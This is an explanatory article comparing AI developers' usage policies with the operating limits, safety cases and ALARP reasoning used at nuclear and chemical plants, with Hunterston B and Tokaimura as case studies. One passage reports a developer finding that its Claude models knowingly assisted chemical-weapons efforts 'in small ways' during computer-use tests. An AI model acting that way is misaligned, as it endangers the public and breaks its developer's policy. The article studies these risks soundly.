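# AI usage policies and access terms compared with the operating limits of nuclear and process plants

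## What are operating limits, usage policies and ALARP arguments?

An operating limit is a condition that the operator of a hazardous plant must keep to while running it, such as a maximum pressure, a minimum number of working pumps, or a cap on how much of some material may sit in one place. The law requires operators of nuclear and chemical plants to stay within sets of such limits. A usage policy is a developer's published list of things that people may not do with its artificial intelligence (AI) model, or may do only on certain conditions. Both kinds of rule confine a system to uses that somebody has judged acceptable. But a plant operator makes rules for its own site and staff, while an AI developer makes them mostly for people it does not know.

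Workers handle plutonium in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves set into the wall. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction, so the operator limits the number of cans inside. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, includes this limit among the examples in its guide for inspectors, *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*. ONR recommends plain wording for such a rule: at most one container of a named type in a named glovebox at any time.

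Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. Under the heading "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", its *Usage Policy* forbids people to use the company's products to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons. The ban ranges from explosives and targeting software to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear devices. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026.

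The glovebox cap binds only the company that holds the nuclear site licence. Licence Condition 23 requires the company to identify such limits and keep to them. The people who carry the cans answer to the licensee, which trains and supervises them and writes their instructions. Anthropic's clause binds anyone who submits an input to its models, including people chatting with the Claude app, businesses that build on its programming interface, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or reseller, and users of other companies' products that contain Claude.

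A worker can spot a breach of the glovebox rule by counting cans. ONR wants limits set in terms that operators can readily measure, and expects the licensee to check compliance continuously where reasonably practicable. A licensee that exceeds a limit must record, investigate and report the event. A breach of the weapons clause is much harder to see, because Anthropic sees the request and the model's reply, and the same question about flight-control code might come from a hobbyist or an arms maker. An Anthropic team runs detection and monitoring, and the company may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off users it suspects of a breach.

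People break the clause. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and conventional weapons development is one of its seven headings. According to *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, an article on the technology news site TNW, Anthropic described six cases of people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, with three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. These are only the cases that Anthropic found, so there may have been more.

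### Safety cases and the safe operating envelope

The cap on cans comes from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Licence Condition 23 requires a licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The case must identify the limits and conditions that keep the facility within its safe operating envelope, the full set of states in which the case has shown that the operator may run it. British licences call these limits "operating rules", and ONR applies the term to every limit on which the safety case relies, even if nobody has labelled it a rule.

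Safety cases originated in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces them to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance had mostly meant following design rules, and critics objected that a developer could follow every rule without examining whether the whole system was safe. A safety case instead requires the developer or operator to argue that the outcome is acceptable, and the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Some critics think safety cases can lend false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

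In their account, a safety case has four parts. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which the arguments are valid. The other parts mean little without the scope. For example, a glovebox containing one can of plutonium may be safe, but if more cans are added, at some number it will become unsafe, even with the same walls and staff. "This glovebox is safe" is therefore shorthand for "this glovebox is safe as long as it holds no more than a certain number of cans", and the claim is unsupported without that limit.

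The same goes for any system that people can operate in more than one way. A state outside the envelope may not lead to an accident, but no one has shown that it won't. Some limits exist only to keep the analysts' assumptions true. ONR gives the example of a safety case that assumes how often or for how long workers will carry out a task. If they start doing it twice as often, the calculated risk no longer describes the plant, even though nothing has broken.

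### As low as reasonably practicable

A safety case needs a standard for "safe enough", and British law sets one. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees and everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety specialists usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees safety in most British workplaces, treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents, according to *ALARP "at a glance"*, its introduction for new staff.

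The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to a case about a death in a coal mine. A large mass of material fell from the side of an underground roadway at Marine Colliery and killed Joseph Edwards, a timberman. The wall was very hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. Behind its surface, a fossilised tree had formed a "glassy slant", a slippery layer that does not bind to the material around it. Edwards's widow sued the mine's owner, the National Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 put an absolute duty on mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from a legal advice charity, an owner in breach could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach.

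The Court of Appeal therefore had to say what an owner must prove. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", and that the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner meets the burden of proof by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

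In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure is worth adopting when its benefits exceed its costs. The Edwards test presumes that the duty holder will adopt the measure unless its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Cases in between take judgement, and the larger the initial risk, the further costs may exceed benefits before the disproportion counts as gross. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* tells inspectors to leave a duty holder's ability to pay out of the judgement.

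ONR reduces the test to two questions: what more could the duty holder do to reduce the risk, and why has the duty holder not done it? In Edwards's mine, the obvious answer to the first was to shore up the wall. Answering the second would have required estimating what shoring cost and how likely a fall was. The first question matters a great deal because a duty holder who never lists a safeguard never has to explain its absence, and an inspector who can name one has found a gap in the argument.

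In most workplaces, duty holders don't do the weighing from scratch, because regulators recognise certain precautions as good practice and following them is normally enough. HSE warns that a new technology may have no relevant good practice. The duty holder then follows whatever practice there is and works from first principles, comparing each further measure with the risk it would remove.

ONR says that complying with operating rules does not automatically make a risk ALARP. An operator might respect the cap on cans for thirty years and still be in breach of its duty because it never fitted a cheap device that would have made a miscount less likely. ONR also expects a risk assessment to cover reasonably foreseeable risks within the duty holder's control or influence, including those that originate outside its own undertaking, if it can take action to reduce them.

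### Safety cases for AI models

Interest in applying this approach to AI was already growing in 2024, when Buhl and colleagues published an early statement of the idea. They noted that academics, governments and two developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had taken up the subject for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They thought it was still largely unclear what an AI safety case would look like, so they sketched one.

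The sketch concerns an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The sketch's objective is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people must be below one in ten million. Its main argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm on that scale even if it tries. The scope states, among other facts, that an AI assistant will monitor activity on the service and flag suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

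An argument from inability barely needs operating limits, because if a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it hardly matters who uses it. For models with more dangerous capabilities, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue instead that effective safeguards are in place, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophe.

Developers have since begun to publish assessments of what their own models might do, and not all of them make the newer arguments easier. In February 2026 Anthropic released a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported its finding that, in certain tests where the models operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". The result bears on the models' willingness more than on their skill.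 A developer with that result would be unwise to rest its whole case on the model refusing harmful requests. The case also has to address who is using the model and for what.

A plutonium glovebox has a purpose, so an engineer can list the ways people will use it and work outwards to the ways they might misuse it. This is harder to do for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use. One customer writes tax software with it while another asks about a rash. Buhl and colleagues accept that the setting in an AI safety case will often be a widespread release in which many users can do open-ended things. Something other than an intended use must then define the limits of the operating envelope.

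An AI developer can restrict access by region, identity check or approved purpose, or build in technical safeguards that block certain outputs. It can instead cite its usage policy, which takes no extra work. On paper, a usage policy looks much like a set of operating limits, since it already divides uses into permitted and forbidden ones.

A usage policy has different origins from a plant's operating limits. ONR expects a plant's limits to come from the safety case, and it tells inspectors to scrutinise any that managers have introduced without that basis. Anthropic revises its usage policy every year in response to its models' new capabilities and customer feedback. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the latest revision also draws on misuse seen over the previous year, including weapons development. A safety case that used the policy as its boundary would rely on a rule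 that Anthropic wrote for other reasons and revised partly because people were breaking it.

### May a safety argument treat a forbidden use as excluded?

If a rule forbids a use but does not reliably prevent it, may a safety argument treat that use as excluded?

An ALARP argument depends heavily on whether a prohibited use counts as inside the envelope. If a developer puts weapons development outside the envelope because its policy forbids it, the risk from weapons development disappears from the first of Asquith's scales. Any further safeguard against it, such as checking every customer's identity, then counts as a sacrifice with no reduction in risk to weigh against it, and the developer has a reason to give for omitting all such safeguards. If the use stays inside the argument, the policy clause is one safeguard among others, and the developer can take credit for it (count it as reducing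 risk by a stated amount) only to the extent that it stops people.

Exclusion has some merit. Every safety case leaves something out of scope, and nuclear sites rely on rules that a person could break. ONR accepts that a site may guard against a chain reaction partly through administrative controls, such as checking the permitted amount before anyone moves more plutonium in. If a safety case could never rely on such rules, it is hard to see how anyone would license a plant that has people working in it.

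But the glovebox analysts must also consider what happens if someone breaks the rule and brings in one can too many, and ONR expects further measures to stop that mistake from causing an accident. ONR lets a licensee leave a limit off the list when the plant physically cannot exceed it, which is a much stronger condition than a rule against exceeding it. Among safeguards, ONR prefers robust engineered protection to administrative controls.

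Anthropic's policy has a similar requirement for cases where Claude controls equipment that could injure someone and no human approves each action. The equipment itself, or a controller that works independently of the model's output, must enforce any limits on speed, force, temperature or pressure.

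## How are operating limits worked out for a plant?

Engineers work out most operating limits backwards from an accident. They calculate the conditions that would start to damage the plant, then set several limits between those conditions and the ones they intend to run it in. Operators who exceed the first limit should still have some margin before damage begins.

*Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2022 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes an annex whose worked example is the temperature of fuel cladding in a pressurised-water reactor. The fuel consists of uranium pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, and water flows past the tubes to carry away the heat. The cladding holds in the radioactive products of the reaction, so a tube that overheats and splits can release them. Operators watch the water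 temperature, which is easier to measure, and analysts calculate how it relates to the cladding temperature.

### From the point of damage to the control room

ONR notes that many operating rules come from design basis analysis, in which analysts list foreseeable faults, such as a pump stopping or a valve closing at the wrong moment. They then assume each fault happens and calculate whether the plant withstands it. The list includes operators' mistakes, like the miscounted can of plutonium. IAEA gives operator error and control system malfunction as reasons the coolant might get hot enough to trigger the automatic protection.

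Next, the analysts need limits on how hot the fuel can get. The specifications for the US EPR, a pressurised-water design, are on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) website and contain two criteria. The first is that there must be at least a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that a film of steam does not form on the hottest fuel rod. Water touching a hot rod normally boils in small bubbles that break away and take heat with them. If the rod gives off heat too fast, the bubbles merge into a film that insulates the rod, and its temperature rises sharply. The second criterion is that the hottest fuel pellet must not melt at its centre.

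Engineers derive safety limits from criteria like these, and the limits mark the outermost boundary of the conditions shown to be safe. In the generic specifications for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor (NRC 2014), the centre of the hottest pellet must stay below 5,080°F (about 2,800°C) when the fuel is fresh. The limit drops by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy produced per tonne of uranium, because used fuel melts at a lower temperature. After 30,000 megawatt-days per tonne, it is 4,906°F. The safety limit for coolant pressure is 2,733.5 pounds per square inch above atmospheric (psig), which is 110% of the system's design pressure of 2,485 psig.

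The IAEA recommends setting safety limits conservatively, so that crossing a single one does not lead to unacceptable consequences. Automatic protection should shut the reactor down before it reaches a safety limit. Engineers have to set the protection to act far enough below the limit to allow for a delay. In the IAEA's diagram, the coolant temperature keeps rising between the point where it reaches the setting and the point where the shutdown takes effect.

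Suppose, using invented figures, that the cladding reaches its safety limit when the coolant reaches 342°C, that the coolant heats up by 3°C a second in the worst fault, and that the protection takes two seconds to work. The coolant will then heat up by 6°C after the protection triggers. If the protection triggers at 335°C, the coolant will peak at 341°C, which is just acceptable. Engineers call 335°C the analytical limit because they use it in the accident calculation.

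If the accident calculation assumes that the protection triggers by the time the coolant reaches 335°C, engineers must set it to trigger at a lower reading, because the thermometer might be wrong. If the thermometer can read up to 2°C low, the setting must be 333°C or less. The calculation then still holds even if the coolant is at 335°C when the protection triggers.

The size of that 2°C allowance matters, and engineers have often got such allowances wrong. According to the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2000), which writes standards for instruments, some plants used to set their protection at exactly the figure in their technical specifications, with no margin. ISA adds that other plants chose settings so close to the end of an instrument's range that drift (a gradual shift in its readings) carried the setting off the scale, so the protection could never trigger. In April 1975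 the society set up a committee to review the problem.

The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) describes the current approach. Engineers estimate each random error so that the estimate covers the true error with 95% probability at a 95% confidence level. If they have too little data for that, they must choose a figure large enough to bound the error and record their reasons. They then combine the random errors and add any error that always acts in the same direction.

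The method used to calculate instrument drift can double or halve the margin allowed for it. If a manufacturer specifies drift of 0.25% of an instrument's range over six months, and the plant recalibrates the instrument only every 24 months, multiplying by four gives 1%. If the drift in one six-month period is independent of the drift in the next, some of it will cancel out, and the engineers can take the square root of the sum of the squares instead: √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5%. NRC staff and outside parties have discussed which method to use. The answer depends on whether an instrument that has started to drift upwards tends to keep going.

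The limit for normal operation is below the protection setting. In the invented example, the limit might be 327°C, with an alarm at 324°C. The alarm gives operators time to lower the temperature before it exceeds the limit. If they are too slow, they still have 6°C in which to recover before the reactor shuts itself down. The IAEA gives a practical reason for the gap as well as a safety one, since without it the safety systems would trip too often.

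The accident calculation also depends on the normal limit, because ONR expects analysts to show that the safety measures cope with a fault that begins when the plant is at the limit of normal operation. In EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, analysts start each accident calculation from the nominal value of a quantity such as pressure or core power, plus or minus the largest steady error, whichever makes the accident worse. The error includes measurement error, ordinary fluctuation and, where relevant, the small band within which the control system doesn't respond. In the invented example, the analysts would start the fault at 329°C if the thermometer could read 2°C low.

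If the calculated temperature peaks above the safety limit, the engineers have to lower the normal limit, lower the protection setting, or install faster protection. Lowering the normal limit usually reduces output, and an over-cautious protection setting causes needless shutdowns, so the final limits are a compromise that engineers may reach only after several rounds.

### The glovebox

ONR's May 2026 guide shows how to build margins for a quantity that changes in steps, such as the amount of plutonium in a glovebox as cans arrive one at a time. Coolant temperature, by contrast, rises smoothly, which gives an alarm time to sound.

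If analysis shows that a glovebox can safely hold four canisters, but nobody can show that five would be safe, the safety limit is four.

The licensee must next protect against foreseeable faults, such as a worker losing count. ONR sets the design-basis limit at two canisters, so the licensee needs safety measures that keep a third out of the glovebox. The limit for normal operation is one, provided the work doesn't require more. A worker who brings in a second canister by mistake has broken an operating rule, but the analysts planned for that state. If the safety measures also fail and a third canister gets in, the glovebox is still within the safety limit. It would take four extra canisters to reach a state that nobody has shown to be safe.

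ONR would typically give the highest grade of importance to the one-canister limit and to the limits that prevent multiple canisters from entering, because workers and their supervisors can control whether a second canister goes in. The safety limit may get a lower grade, although it is closest to an accident, because the glovebox would approach it only in extreme conditions, when several protections had already failed and a fifth canister was on its way.

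Suppose instead that analysis can show only two canisters to be safe. The design-basis limit and the safety limit then coincide at two. If the normal limit stays at one, a worker's miscount still leaves the glovebox in a safe state. But if the safety measures fail and let in a third canister, the glovebox is outside the safety limit, whereas in the four-canister case it would still be inside. ONR accepts this where wider margins aren't reasonably practicable, but expects the safety case to show that enough defence in depth remains, meaning enough separate layers of protection that one failure doesn't lead to an accident.

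A licensee can also gain a margin by limiting a second quantity. A chain reaction depends on both the mass of plutonium and the amount of moderator, a material such as water that slows neutrons and makes a chain reaction easier. ONR describes a double-contingency approach in which the licensee limits the two independently, so it would take two separate breaches to go beyond the conditions the safety measures are meant to handle. ONR wants the licensee to set both limits at the level of normal operation so that staff catch a breach of either one early.

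### The American categories and Criterion 2

In the United States, NRC attaches a reactor's operating limits to its licence as technical specifications. Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (online as eCFR's *Technical specifications*) governs these and covers six kinds of item for a working reactor. The table gives an example of each, mostly from NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text on boiling-water reactors.

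| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | Bounds on important process variables that protect the barriers against a radioactive release | Coolant pressure of at most 2,733.5 psig in the AP1000 |
| Limiting safety system settings | Readings at which automatic protection acts, early enough to prevent a breach of a safety limit | The settings that trigger an automatic shutdown |
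| Limiting conditions for operation | The lowest capability or performance of equipment with which the plant may run safely | Emergency cooling systems in working order |
| Surveillance requirements | Tests, calibrations and inspections of the equipment and limits | A periodic check of each instrument channel |
| Design features | Materials and geometry that would significantly affect safety if someone altered them | The number of control rods and fuel bundles in the core |
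| Administrative controls | Organisation, procedures, record-keeping, audit and reporting | The minimum crew on a shift |

Limiting conditions for operation make up much of a typical set of specifications. Each one comes with instructions for what to do when the plant doesn't meet it. In one example in NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse plants, the operators have seven days to repair a broken pump. If they miss that deadline, they must take the reactor out of operation within the next six hours and bring it to cold shutdown within 36 hours of the same deadline.

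Engineers also have to work out the seven days. A reactor with one pump out is more exposed to a fault, but shutting down has risks too, because it disturbs the plant and adds to the operators' workload. The IAEA recommends calculating how much risk each extra day adds by using probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. It advises operators to adopt a shorter period than they calculate. Under some American specifications, a plant may calculate its own repair time from its current condition, up to 30 days.

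A nuclear plant has too many components for each to have its own limiting condition. Since 1995 the regulation has contained four criteria, and any item that meets at least one of them must have a limiting condition. Criterion 1 covers the instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the boundary that holds the coolant. Criterion 3 covers equipment that the plant mainly relies on to control an accident. Criterion 4 covers equipment that experience or probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

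Criterion 2 is the most relevant to AI usage rules. It covers any "process variable, design feature, or operating restriction" that serves as an initial condition in the analysis of accidents that break or threaten a barrier against radioactive release. If analysts assume that the plant is in a certain condition when such an accident begins, the licence must require the operator to keep it in that condition.

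NRC's training manual gives the example of the water level in a boiling-water reactor's suppression pool, a large body of water inside the containment. If a steam pipe breaks, the steam flows into the pool and condenses, which keeps the pressure down. Analysts have to assume how much water is in the pool when the pipe breaks. If the pool later holds less than that, a real break could raise the pressure above what the containment has been shown to withstand. The level therefore becomes a limiting condition, and operators must restore it in the time allowed or shut the reactor down.

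Criterion 2 lets analysts rely on an operating restriction, which in one respect supports using a rule to limit what a safety argument must cover. The analysts do not have to examine every accident as if the operators had ignored all their limits beforehand. In return, they must make the assumption a binding condition, with checks and a required response when the plant fails to meet it. The assumption can cover only the state of the plant before the accident. Analysts must still consider a broken pipe, however firmly the maintenance rules forbid neglecting the pipework. Someone applying the same approach to an AI model would have to decide whether a forbidden use is more like the water level, which the operator controls, or the broken pipe.

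The criteria also allow some limits to be left out of the technical specifications. Fire suppression systems used to appear in the standard specifications, but plants now control them through other documents that the licence refers to. According to the NRC's manual, amending technical specifications is slow and costly, so plants have a reason to keep them short. British licensees have less freedom to do this, since a limit in the safety case counts as an operating rule even if it isn't labelled as one.

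NRC's newer licensing rules, in Part 53 of the same title, tie the limits more directly to what the plant could release. The eCFR section *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* requires the specifications to limit the amount of radioactive material in the reactor system where a design-basis accident could otherwise cause a release above the safety criteria. This limit is closer to the cap on cans in a glovebox. The older rules may change too. Power Magazine reports that in July 2026 NRC proposed 17 reforms affecting eight parts of its regulations, including Part 50.

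### Chemical and other process plants

Chemical plants have operating limits for similar reasons. In a vessel where two liquids react and give off heat, the reaction can run out of control above a certain temperature because it produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. Running the vessel too cold is also dangerous. The liquids then react slowly and build up unused, and if the vessel warms up later they may all react at once. The operator therefore needs both a lower and an upper temperature limit.

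The main American rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It applies to workplaces that hold more than set quantities of listed dangerous chemicals, or large quantities of flammable gases and liquids. The employer must compile written information on the process, including "safe upper and lower limits" for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and must evaluate what would happen if the process went outside them.

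A team then carries out a hazard analysis. In one common method, the hazard and operability study, the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if flow were higher than intended, lower, absent or in the wrong direction. For each deviation, the team identifies causes, consequences and existing protections. The results can show that a limit is in the wrong place or that nothing would stop the process from crossing it.

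Finally, the people running the plant have to know the limits. The OSHA standard requires written operating procedures to include the limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. For the reaction vessel, an operator should be able to read about the maximum temperature, the risk of a runaway reaction above it, and what to do as the temperature approaches it. The employer must certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate.

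In practice, engineers often arrange the protection in layers much like a reactor's, with an alarm first, an automatic shutdown above it, and a relief valve that opens before the vessel bursts. But the OSHA standard is less strict than the nuclear rules about how limits are derived. It has no equivalent of Criterion 2 and no 95% rule for instrument error. Employers also don't have to submit their limits to OSHA for approval, so the limits depend heavily on how well the employer's own team did its analysis.

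Britain regulates its most hazardous chemical sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH). Operators must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, which HSE interprets as a duty to make the risk ALARP. Operators of sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must also send the authorities a safety report showing that they have identified the major accident hazards and taken the necessary measures, and that the site's design, construction, operation and maintenance are adequately safe and reliable.

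Under COMAH, the operator decides which limits it needs as it makes its case. COMAH has no list of limit types like the one in section 50.36. If the safety report relies on a storage tank never being more than 90% full, for example, the operator needs a maximum level, a way to measure the level, and something that stops the filling in time. An inspector can ask where the 90% came from and what keeps the tank below it.

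### The golden thread

Someone should be able to trace any limit back to the analysis that produced it. ONR expects this link, which it notes is sometimes called a "golden thread", to be clear and well described. NRC's training manual gives a simple example. If the safety analysis used a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig, the technical specifications will set the limit at the same value.

Most operating limits take several steps to derive. For coolant temperature, the derivation starts with a fault and a calculation of boiling on the hottest fuel rod. This leads to a safety limit, an analytical limit, an allowance for instrument error, a protection setting and finally a figure on an alarm panel. The IAEA recommends a written justification for every limit, readily available to staff, for example in the control room. American applicants must submit a summary of the reasons for their technical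 specifications, except for the administrative controls. These reasons are not part of the specifications, and plants keep them in a companion volume called the Bases. In its manual, the NRC instructs trainees to always consult the Bases before reaching a conclusion. ONR warns that the derivation can become complex at plants that use technical specifications, and wants qualified staff and clear procedures for deriving them.

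The link between a limit and the calculations behind it matters most when something changes. If engineers replace a pump with a slower one, they need to know which accident calculations relied on the old pump's flow and which limits came out of those calculations. The IAEA recommends checking every plant modification for its effect on the limits, and reviewing the limits periodically even without modifications, because equipment ages. An operator who wants to relax a limit can also look up what it protects, and has to redo the analysis before changing the figure.

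Under the American regulation, if a licence doesn't designate any technical specifications, the whole safety analysis report counts as the technical specifications, and the operator is bound by everything in it.

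## How are plant limits enforced, and what happens when they are broken?

In Britain, Licence Condition 23, one of 36 standard conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), imposes the duty to stay within operating limits. Its first paragraph requires a safety case and makes the limits identified in that case operating rules.

Under the second, ONR may require the licensee to put its rules before a nuclear safety committee. The committee has at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operations. It only gives advice, but a licensee that intends to reject it must tell ONR why.

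The main duty, in the third paragraph, is for the licensee to ensure that operations are "at all times controlled and carried out in compliance with" the rules. A supervisor who notices anything that might affect safety must tell the licensee immediately, even if no one has broken a rule. The licensee must then act on it, and record, investigate and report it under Licence Condition 7, which covers incidents.

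Under the last three paragraphs, the licensee must submit for approval any rule that ONR specifies, and may not alter an approved rule without ONR's approval. They also let ONR agree to suspend an approved rule temporarily if it thinks circumstances make this necessary. ONR expects a request for suspension to include a safety justification, an end date and the procedures that will apply in the meantime.

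ONR approves only a small part of the rules a plant's operators must obey. EDF Energy, which runs Britain's power reactors, used to need approval for even minor changes to any previously approved rule. In its *Review of regulation under Licence Condition 23*, ONR called this unnecessarily onerous and decided to require approval only for changes to the rules with the highest nuclear safety significance. The licensee controls other changes itself, and ONR inspects how it does so.

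ONR tells its inspectors to interpret "at all times" in light of what is reasonably practicable and the arguments in the safety case. For some rules, the phrase may mean one check per shift.

### Checks and repair times

For each surveillance requirement, or scheduled check, ONR expects the licensee's instructions to state what staff check, in what circumstances and how often, what counts as a pass, what they record and who is responsible. People who did not make the records should then evaluate them.

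How often staff should check a limit depends on how fast the quantity can change and how much harm a breach could do. Staff might watch a temperature continuously and also record it every hour, and confirm at each shift handover that safety equipment is available. If a limit applies only during part of a reactor's start-up, they might check it a few times a year. For stored waste or a reactor without fuel, years may pass between inspections. ONR wants large margins in those cases, because a breach just after one inspection could go unnoticed until the next.

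The time allowed for repairs or maintenance can shrink as more equipment goes out of service. ONR gives the example of a reactor that normally needs all four of its emergency feed pumps, which supply cooling water if the usual supply fails. Its technical specifications might let the plant run with three pumps for perhaps 24 hours while staff maintain the fourth, possibly at reduced power or with extra checks on other systems. They might also let it run with two pumps for a shorter period, under further conditions. If the operators can't restore the pumps in time, they must carry out a controlled shutdown.

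The plant doesn't break the rule during the time allowed to restore the pump, provided the operators take the required actions. ONR still expects them to start work immediately, because the plant is at higher risk while the pump is out of service. Separately, Licence Condition 27 prohibits the licensee from operating a plant unless suitable and sufficient safety devices are connected and in good working order, so a licensee that wants to run without the pump has to justify it in the safety case.

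American rules are strictest about safety limits. Under section 50.36 of the eCFR, an operator whose reactor exceeds a safety limit must shut it down, notify the NRC, investigate the cause and record what it has done to prevent a repeat. The reactor may not restart until the NRC authorises it. But a fuel reprocessing plant that exceeds a safety limit need not shut down if shutting down would further reduce the margin of safety.

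### When regulators act

ONR does not normally prosecute a licensee for breaking an operating rule, and its guide for inspectors lists the contrary belief as a common misconception. Its enforcement decisions depend on factors including the hazard, how far the licensee lost control, and how culpable the licensee was. The same factors apply to limits not formally labelled as rules.

Licensees report an exceedance to ONR only if it breaks a rule that the safety case identifies as reportable. ONR wants the reporting threshold set where a breach shows a material loss of control, so that routine variation doesn't create excessive paperwork for either side. There are therefore probably more breaches than reported exceedances. When ONR receives a report, it considers the possible consequences, the licensee's responsibility, how long the breach went undiscovered and whether the licensee had failed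 to learn from an earlier one.

Under Licence Condition 31, ONR can also direct a licensee to shut down any plant or process on the site, which may worry an operator more than a fine. The licensee may not start it again without ONR's consent.

Under NRC's enforcement policy in the United States, a plant whose repair time is about to run out can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, a temporary decision not to enforce a particular specification. The usual reason is that a forced shutdown would disturb the plant without making anyone safer. NRC can still take action over whatever caused the problem.

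### Hunterston B: cracks beyond the agreed number

Each of the two reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland had a core of around 3,000 graphite fuel bricks, with channels for fuel and for the control rods that stop the chain reaction. Radiation shrinks the bricks over decades, and late in the reactor's life some crack. If enough bricks crack, the channels could distort and obstruct the control rods, particularly in an earthquake.

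EDF Energy's safety case allowed up to 350 cracked bricks in Reactor 3, although its analysis showed that the core would still function with 700. The company inspected the core at intervals and used a statistical model to predict how many bricks would crack before the next inspection.

In March 2018 an inspection of a reactor at Hunterston B found more than 350 cracks, which was over the limit. According to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), the predictions had been too low because they left out the way one cracked brick can crack its neighbours. The reactor had presumably passed the limit while it was running, without anyone knowing. The BBC's *Over 350 cracks found in Hunterston B nuclear reactor* reported ONR's view at the time that the safety case had a significant margin beyond the limit and that the reactor had operated safely.

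Reactor 3 stayed shut until August 2020, because EDF Energy needed ONR's agreement to a new safety case and its consent to restart. ONR (2020) reported that its assessment had taken more than two years. The new case allowed about six months of operation instead of setting a figure equivalent to the 350. It predicted up to 781 cracked bricks by the end of that time and raised the tolerable number from 700 to 1,331.

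When EDF Energy moved the boundary, it also made parts of its analysis harsher. It added the rocking of the building in a once-in-10,000-years earthquake, and it cut the assumed strength of some of the keys that hold the bricks together by 45%. A sceptic could still say that the company moved the boundary to fit the plant, since the prediction was above even the old ceiling of 700. But most of the predicted cracks were narrow single ones, and bricks with those behave much like intact bricks. The forecast was for 49 bricks with two or more cracks, and the tolerable number was 300. ONR's graphite inspector noted that the case showed no margin beyond 1,331, but judged the gap between that figure and the predicted state sufficient.

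In April 2021 ONR allowed both Hunterston reactors a final run of about six months each before EDF Energy removed the fuel (ONR, 2021). The limit had force because EDF Energy could not restart the reactors without the regulator's approval. EDF Energy lost more than two years of output from Reactor 3 because of the breach.

### Tokaimura: a mass limit exceeded nearly seven times over

On 30 September 1999, three workers at the JCO company's fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing uranium for an experimental reactor. The company usually handled uranium containing 3–5% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. This batch contained about 18.8%, so a much smaller amount could start a reaction.

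JCO had been mixing the uranium solution in columns of "safe geometry", meaning a shape that lets too many neutrons escape for a chain reaction to continue. According to CEA, the French atomic energy commission, the workers replaced the columns with a wider tank that had a mechanical stirrer, to make mixing easier. The tank did not have a safe shape, so safety depended on a limit of 2.4 kg of uranium. The workers dissolved the uranium in 2.4 kg batches but kept adding batches to the tank until it held more than 16 kg.

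The chain reaction lasted about 20 hours. The worker with the highest radiation dose died that December, and a second died the following April. The authorities ordered about 310,000 people to stay indoors, and the Japanese regulator revoked JCO's business licence.

NRC (2000) reviewed the accident for lessons for American plants. It found that JCO's staff had begun departing from the approved procedure several years earlier. The company then wrote a second procedure, apparently to speed up production. Its spokesmen told the media that the company had not submitted this procedure to the regulator because it knew it would be rejected. NRC says the safety management division never approved it either. CEA's account differs slightly. It says the operator's safety group had approved two earlier changes, but not the switch to the tank.

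Other factors made a breach more likely. JCO had laid off about a third of its workforce within the previous year and was under pressure to meet the order. It had not run this process for about three years, and two of the three workers had never operated it. The World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, an industry body's account, adds that the workers had used the same method many times with uranium enriched to below 5%. That experience would have given them reason to think it was safe.

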